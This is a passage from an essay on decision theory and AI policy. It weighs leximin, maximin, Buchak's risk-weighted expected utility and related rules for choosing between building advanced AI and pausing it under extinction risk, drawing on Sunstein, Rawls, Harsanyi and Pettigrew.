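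Amodei does say Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. But his plan is to build unless bad news arrives, whereas the staged plan is to wait for good news. If the bad news always came in time, building first would give (0, 6, 10, 10), which is better than the staged plan. If it came too late, building first would give (0, 0, 10, 10). A chooser who can't tell which will happen has to split state 2 into a state with a timely warning and one without. Building first then gives (0, 6, 0, 10, 10) and the staged plan gives (0, 6, 6, 9, 9). Leximin favors the staged plan, even if late warnings are extremely unlikely.

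That comparison assumes that researchers can learn whether AI is controllable without building the dangerous system, although Bostrom expects the fastest progress once they have it to study. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The staged plan relies on research reaching an answer, so it needs an argument that this will happen.

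Amodei and Lifland disagree largely about how long that would take. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of their Chinese rivals. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than that lead. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, even though it could be costly for Anthropic.

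Lifland also proposes deciding in stages, but his later decision depends on learning whether China will stop. If China would race whatever the United States did, a pause would no longer save humanity in state 2, because an uncontrollable Chinese system would be just as deadly. Leximin would then favor resuming, as he does, even if nobody yet knew whether AI could be controlled. If China would stop too, a pause could still save humanity in state 2 and give researchers time to learn whether AI can be controlled.

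## Whether a one-time choice for all humanity justifies a worst-case rule

Someone could accept the objections so far and still think that a choice about human extinction calls for a worst-case rule. People often defend expected value by pointing to what happens over many repetitions. An insurer that charges slightly more than its average claim loses money on some customers but profits overall. Humanity can't make up for extinction with better results in later choices. No one has good evidence of how likely such an unprecedented event is, either. So, the argument goes, people should avoid the worst that could happen.

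### Single chances and repeated dangers

The first part of this argument is somewhat persuasive. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) compares a coin that pays $10 for heads and nothing for tails with one that pays $4 either way. Reasonable people can disagree about which to choose for a single flip, but over a long series almost everyone should prefer the first coin. In 100 flips it pays $500 on average, and the chance of getting less than the safe $400 is under 2%. Caution is therefore easier to justify in a one-time choice, though this doesn't show how much caution is right.

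Expected utility also has a defense that doesn't rely on repetition. Its axioms apply to single gambles, so anyone who accepts them all must rank even a once-in-history gamble by its expected utility. They can still be cautious by giving extinction a very low utility. A critic has to reject one of the axioms, and Buchak rejects independence. The best-known evidence against it comes from Maurice Allais, whose example Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, presents as a lottery with 100 tickets:

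| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A and C to D. But A and B pay the same on the first 89 tickets, as do C and D, and on the other 11 tickets A is identical to C and B to D. Under Independence, therefore, anyone who prefers B to A must also prefer D to C. Buchak thinks the common preferences can be rational, because certainty is worth something and B offers it while D doesn't.

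Even if she is right, this doesn't help leximin. Because leximin is separable, it ranks B above A and D above C, as independence requires. It departs from expected utility by violating the Archimedean axiom, since under leximin no improvement elsewhere can make up for one more fatal state. Whether that is reasonable has little to do with how often the choice comes up.

Humanity will also face more than one choice of this kind. If it accepted a 1% risk of extinction in each of 100 independent choices, it would have only about a 37% chance of surviving them all. Repetition doesn't reassure humanity as it does an insurer, because a single extinction ends the series. But it does give another reason to set one limit for the whole series, as a developer could for its training runs. Maximin can't help set this limit, because it doesn't distinguish a careful series from a reckless one if both could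 end in extinction.

Following maximin in every choice could also be ruinous. Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to 1,000 hazards with unknown chances of catastrophe, and up to 1,000 others that would be extremely bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90% chance of happening. Removing any of them is expensive. If it followed maximin, the society might spend everything on one potential catastrophe and have nothing left for dangers that were almost certain.

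Judging one choice at a time can mislead a mildly cautious person as well as someone who follows leximin. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, describes a birdwatcher who prefers a nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species to one where she will see either 100 or none, depending on whether the migration has started. The next day she has a similar choice, but the risky reserve now has 100 species exactly when the first risky reserve had none. By choosing the safe reserve both times she sees 98 species, but the two risky reserves together would have guaranteed her 100. Pettigrew replies that if she knows about both choices in advance, she will plan for them together and see the 100. This reply is harder to apply to civilizations, which seldom know about their choices that far ahead.

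### Weak probabilities

The other part of the argument is that nobody knows the probabilities. Sunstein cites John Maynard Keynes's complaint that people cope with such ignorance by assuming that the future will resemble the past, and he agrees that this is a poor guide. Someone who assumes this might conclude that AI will do no horrific harm because earlier technologies did none.

Weak evidence can still narrow the possibilities. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) criticizes researchers for "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on assumptions they can't support. One form is "dueling certitudes", in which experts with different assumptions make contradictory predictions. He wants researchers to report the whole range of results that the data and credible assumptions allow, and someone who has such a range is no longer in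 complete ignorance.

Knowing the range of possible costs and benefits is sometimes enough to settle a choice. In one of Sunstein's examples, a new technology, perhaps some use of AI, has costs of $500 million and benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. A ban would be a mistake because even the lowest benefit exceeds the costs. But if the costs could be anything from zero to human extinction, and the benefits anything from zero to trillions of dollars, comparing the ranges doesn't settle the choice.

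Having poorly supported probabilities and having only one chance are also reasons for different kinds of caution. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes ambiguity aversion from risk avoidance and argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for precaution. An ambiguity-averse chooser who can't settle on a probability acts as if the probability were unfavorable. A risk-avoidant chooser gives worse outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known.

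A puzzle in the post *Knightian uncertainty* shows that the option with the highest minimum expected gain can have a much worse possible outcome than the alternative. A chooser faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B. In the first box, A has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of winning $99,300, for an expected gain of $3, while B pays a certain $2. In the second box, A's expected gain is $5 and B pays a certain $10. An ambiguity-averse chooser who compares the lowest expected gains picks A, because $3 is more than $2. They will almost certainly lose $1,000, although they couldn't have lost anything by choosing B.

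### Rawls's conditions and Sunstein's

Rawls did not think maximin was a good rule in general. He called it a "rule of thumb" for special circumstances and gave three conditions that together make it reasonable:

- **Unknown probabilities:** the chooser has no reliable way to say how likely the outcomes are.
- **Little to gain:** the chooser cares very little about getting more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
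- **Unacceptable alternatives:** the other options could lead to outcomes that one could hardly accept.

Gardiner argues that climate change meets all three. The climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the cost of cutting emissions is manageable by comparison.

Sunstein raises the objection that these conditions make the rule trivial, because a society should obviously remove a possible catastrophe if it gives up almost nothing by doing so. Real precautions usually require large sacrifices, and then people do care about what they give up. Eliminating the worst cases from AI, for example, would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

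He defends maximin against another common objection, that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow it. The objection works if the chooser knows that the worst case is extremely unlikely. But a chooser who knows nothing about the probabilities may follow maximin without being willing to make any sacrifice to avoid a tiny risk. By the same reasoning, the objection also works against a chooser who can put a low upper bound on the risk.

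Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but allows four exceptions: when the worst cases are very bad and reasonably likely; when they are very unlikely but so bad that preventing them is worth the cost in expected value; when the probability distribution has a "fat tail", which makes extreme outcomes more likely than usual; and when regulators cannot assign probabilities at all. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already favors the precaution under the first two exceptions, so they give no reason for a separate rule. Regulators who know about a fat tail can also include it in the expected value. Only the last exception calls for a rule without probabilities, and Sunstein adds that this exception becomes difficult when the precaution is very costly or would prevent very large gains.

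In his later article, Sunstein compares two options. The first has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and the second has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin selects the first. Sunstein thinks this makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if that difference hardly matters and 15 is much better than 10. So even without probabilities, he wants choosers to consider how large the differences between outcomes are, which maximin and leximin ignore.

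### No acceptable minimum

Rawls's argument depends on a safe option. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, point out that in his thought experiment, a person could live with even the worst position under the recommended option. They argue that climate policy offers no such option, because measures against climate change may carry catastrophic risks of their own. Nobody knows in enough detail what a worldwide energy system without carbon emissions would look like, and an ambitious policy could provoke voters into electing a government that does nothing.

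The difficulty is greater in the running table, where every option's worst outcome is extinction. Maximin therefore guarantees a minimum of 0, and a chooser would meet Rawls's "little to gain" condition only by caring very little whether humanity did better than extinction. Nobody worried about extinction has that attitude. The guarded pause doesn't help, because it is still fatal in state 1.

If the chooser could rule out states 1 and 3, pausing would guarantee a 6, and Rawls's conditions might hold, depending on how much the chooser cared about getting from 6 to 10. Many people would find survival without advanced AI good enough, but someone old or ill who hoped for the medicine in Bostrom's model might not.

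When two options have roughly equivalent worst cases, Sunstein would choose the one with a much better upside, as maximax does. In the running table, that means building. If building led to a dictatorship in state 3, comparing best outcomes would still favor building, but leximin would favor pausing.

A defender of leximin might apply Rawls's reasoning only to the futures in which humanity survives. In the dictatorship case, pausing gives 6 whenever it isn't fatal, while building gives 3 or 10. If a 6 is acceptable and a dictatorship is not, pausing looks like the safe option again. But humanity survives in states 2 and 4 if it pauses, and in states 3 and 4 if it builds. Pausing therefore guarantees a 6 only if the state happens to be 2 or 4, which is a much weaker guarantee than the one Rawls had in mind.

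The main reasons for maximin give leximin little support here. Maximin would be justified if some option guaranteed an acceptable outcome, but none does. Having only one chance may justify extra caution, but it does not justify giving the second-worst outcome absolute priority when the worst outcomes tie. Not knowing the probabilities is a reason to be suspicious of counting states as much as it is a reason not to use probabilities.

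Leximin needs its own justification, and the best available one combines admissibility with separability. But equal weights also satisfy both axioms, so the case for leximin still depends on assuming that outcomes can only be ranked. Sunstein quotes Kelsey's argument that when outcomes can only be ranked, nobody can accuse a lexicographic rule of sacrificing large gains for small ones, because "large" and "small" have no meaning. Sunstein replies that people can often judge the size of the differences. They surely can when they compare extinction with a somewhat less prosperous future.

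### Harsanyi, Rawls and a compromise

The economist John Harsanyi (1975) argues in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?* that maximin leads to absurd decisions. His example is a New Yorker who can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, maximin favors the dull job. If we add the possibility that a bus kills the New Yorker who stays home, maximin ranks the two jobs equally, as it does building and pausing.

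Rawls had replied to this kind of objection in 1974 by saying that he meant maximin for the basic institutions of a society, not for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat a patient. A choice about AI is large enough, but his argument also relied on there being an acceptable minimum, and the size of the choice doesn't guarantee one.

Behind this dispute is a disagreement about ignorance. Both men asked which society people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in it. Harsanyi gave them an equal chance of being anyone, which leads to maximizing average welfare. Rawls rejected those probabilities and arrived at maximin. Gajdos and Kandil (2008), in *The ignorant observer*, treat ignorance as a set containing every possible probability distribution over who one might be. From axioms that include anonymity and a limited form of neutrality towards uncertainty, they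 derive the rule

*V*(*y*) = *θ* · min *V*ᵢ(*y*) + (1 − *θ*) · (1/*n*) Σ *V*ᵢ(*y*),

where *V*ᵢ(*y*) is person *i*'s welfare under policy *y* and *θ* lies between 0 and 1. Setting *θ* to 0 gives Harsanyi's rule and setting it to 1 gives Rawls's, so impartiality alone can't settle the dispute.

With *θ* at 1, a person must find being the worst-off member of society for certain at least as good as not knowing who they will be. With *θ* at 0, giving everything to one of two people is as good as giving each of them half. Gajdos and Kandil recommend a value in between, and think Rawls might not have minded a compromise, since he wrote of his maximin criterion, "I do not wish to overemphasize this criterion".

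However, if we apply their formula to states instead of people, it adds no caution when the worst outcomes tie. Every option in the running table has a minimum of 0, so only the averages affect the ranking. These are 5 for building, 4.5 for the guarded pause and 3 for the ordinary pause. Building therefore ranks first even if *θ* is 0.99.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Buchak's alternative also gives extra weight to bad outcomes, but it doesn't single out the very worst one. Let *u*₁ ≤ … ≤ *u*ₙ be the values of an option's possible outcomes, and let *P*ₖ be the probability of getting at least *u*ₖ. The option's risk-weighted expected utility is

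REU = *u*₁ + Σₖ₌₂ⁿ *r*(*P*ₖ)(*u*ₖ − *u*ₖ₋₁).

The chooser starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of getting it. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², improvements count for less, especially when they are unlikely.

In one of Buchak's examples, law school offers a 99% chance of a career worth 1, and music school a 10% chance of a career worth 10. Music has the slightly higher expected utility, 1 against 0.99. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², law scores about 0.98 and music only 0.1. Buchak thinks either choice is reasonable, because people may balance safety against ambition in different ways. But she thinks the most cautious reasonable people give the worse half of the possibilities about five times as much weight as the better half, which roughly corresponds to *r*(*p*) = *p*^2.5. She considers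 maximin unreasonable because it gives no weight to the chance of something better.

The next table applies her rule to the running case, with a 5% chance of the other hazard. It shows how likely it must be that people cannot control AI before pausing ranks above building.

| Attitude to risk | Pausing ranks first if the chance is above |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, *r*(*p*) = *p* | 43% |
| *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 26% |
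| *r*(*p*) = *p*^2.5 | 23% |
| *r*(*p*) = *p*^10 | 10% |
| Lexical utility rule | 5% |

As the exponent grows, the threshold approaches the lexical utility rule's 5%. The most cautious attitude Buchak considers reasonable stops well short of that.

If the four states are equally likely and *r*(*p*) = *p*², the outcomes from worst to best have weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. The guarded pause then scores 3.375, building 2.5 and the ordinary pause 1.5, the same order as under leximin. If building leads to dictatorship in state 3, its score falls to about 1.19, below the ordinary pause, which again matches leximin. But the pause with a remnant of survivors overtakes building only if the survivors' future is worth more than about 1.33, whereas under leximin any value above 0 is enough. A chooser can therefore have much of leximin's caution without its absolute priorities, provided they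 have rough probabilities and can say how much better one outcome is than another.

### When caution counts against survival

Caution doesn't always favor efforts to keep humanity alive. Pettigrew considers four futures: a long, happy one, a middling one, early extinction, and a long future of misery in which, for example, a small elite enslaves nearly everyone. He values the happy future at 10¹⁹, the miserable one at −10¹⁹, and the other two close to zero by comparison. He puts the chance of the happy future at one in a million and the miserable one at one in a billion.

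Suppose a donation to prevent extinction slightly raises the chance of the happy future, and raises the chance of the miserable one by a third as much. Expected utility favors donating because the gain is three times the loss. But with *r*(*p*) = *p*², a small increase in an already tiny chance of the best outcome adds very little weight, so the weight added to the miserable future is more than 300,000 times the weight added to the happy one. Pettigrew finds that with his numbers, a moderately risk-averse person who wants to maximize total happiness should prefer a charity that works towards a painless end to humanity. He expects many readers to treat this conclusion as a reason to reject the assumptions behind it.

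One such assumption is that only pleasure and pain matter. If art, science and other achievements are valuable in themselves, the happy future may be better than the miserable one is bad. Another is that the choice is between preventing extinction and hastening it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, argue that someone who fears a miserable future should work directly against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. If both reduce the risk of misery equally, making good futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. They add that attempts to hasten extinction would probably not stay voluntary or peaceful, and could make a miserable future more likely. These replies seem to defeat the practical conclusion, but they leave the problem that a very cautious chooser may see survival as the gamble.

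That problem is worse for leximin because it arises without specially chosen numbers. Suppose building and pausing could each lead, in a single state, to a future worse than extinction, with a value of −1. Certain extinction has a worst outcome of 0, so maximin and leximin both rank it above building and pausing, however unlikely the −1 is and however good the other futures are. A defender of leximin could add that deliberately ending humanity is never permissible, as most people believe, but then that prohibition, not leximin, would rule out the worst choice.

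### Choosing for everyone

Individuals may take any reasonable attitude to risk in their own lives, but officials who decide about AI choose for everybody. Under Buchak's "Risk Principle", someone deciding for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. In her example, a carpool driver discovers that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without working belts, but not to make them late by repairing the belts.

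Since nobody knows how future people will feel about risk, Buchak concludes that climate policy should be very cautious on their behalf. In her simplified example, unrestricted industry brings future people a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and otherwise a benefit of 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of disaster to 1% but gives up the benefit. Industry has the better expected utility, at −25 against −100. With the risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*^2.5, however, industry scores about −764 and limiting emissions about −248, so limiting emissions ranks higher.

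Pettigrew thinks the principle goes too far, because it would let a one-in-a-million chance that somebody is extremely cautious decide the matter. A government may build nuclear power stations, for example, even though some citizens reasonably think them too dangerous. He would instead combine everyone's attitudes to risk and give the cautious ones extra weight. In his example, a climber is leading a roped party of eight up a mountain. Five would risk serious injury to reach the summit and three would not, and Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. He uses this weighting to extend his argument about extinction to people who are not risk-averse themselves.

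Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should count at all, except perhaps when the chooser is an elected representative or legal proxy. They suggest that a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent would explain the intuition about the climbers more naturally, though they don't claim that such a duty exists. To show what goes wrong when a policy follows everyone's attitudes, they describe two people who each prefer their prospects under the first of these policies:

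| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy: Ann | Small benefit | Small benefit | Small benefit |
| First policy: Bob | Large benefit | Nothing | Nothing |
| Second policy: Ann | Large benefit | Nothing | Small benefit |
| Second policy: Bob | Small benefit | Small benefit | Nothing |

Ann prefers the first policy because she likes its certainty. Bob will probably get nothing either way, so he prefers it too, for its chance of the large benefit. These are the same preferences as in Allais's lottery. But whatever happens, the two policies produce the same benefits and differ only in who gets them. An impartial official would have no reason to make anyone else worse off to get the first policy, even though both Ann and Bob prefer it.

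Decisions about extinction, such as whether humanity builds or pauses, raise a further difficulty because they affect which future people will ever live. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a parent choosing between two possible children. The first would face a gamble and grow up hating risk, while the second would have a safe life and grow up loving risk. Each child's attitude to risk favors having the other child. Mogensen argues that to respect people's attitudes, an official should first evaluate each person's prospects by that person's own standards and then combine the results. This isn't possible for people who exist in some outcomes and not in others.

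The seatbelt and climbing examples also depend on a safe default. The driver can arrive late and the climbers can go down. Officials deciding whether to build AI have no such default. Pausing exposes people to other hazards for longer and building exposes them to loss of control, so either choice imposes a risk of extinction without everyone's consent. Someone who dies because of a pause could complain as reasonably as someone who dies because of AI.

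Officials therefore have a weak case for imposing leximin on everyone. It is more extreme than any attitude Buchak considers reasonable, and there is little sign that people want it. Sunstein cites experiments by Frohlich and Oppenheimer in which most people, asked how to distribute goods, preferred maximizing the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum to either following Rawls's principle or maximizing the average alone. The experiments concerned income rather than extinction, and the options here offer no such minimum, but the results suggest that people want protection against very bad outcomes without giving that protection absolute priority.

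Sunstein would still allow officials to take strong protective measures against AI when the probabilities are unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If they end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it." Excessive precaution is easiest to accept when the measures don't create a comparable danger. The guarded pause, for instance, is better than the ordinary pause whatever one's attitude to risk. The choice between the guarded pause and building does depend on that attitude, but favoring the guarded pause doesn't require extreme risk aversion. If the four states are equally likely, expected utility narrowly favors building, while Buchak's rule favors the guarded pause with an exponent above about 1.26.
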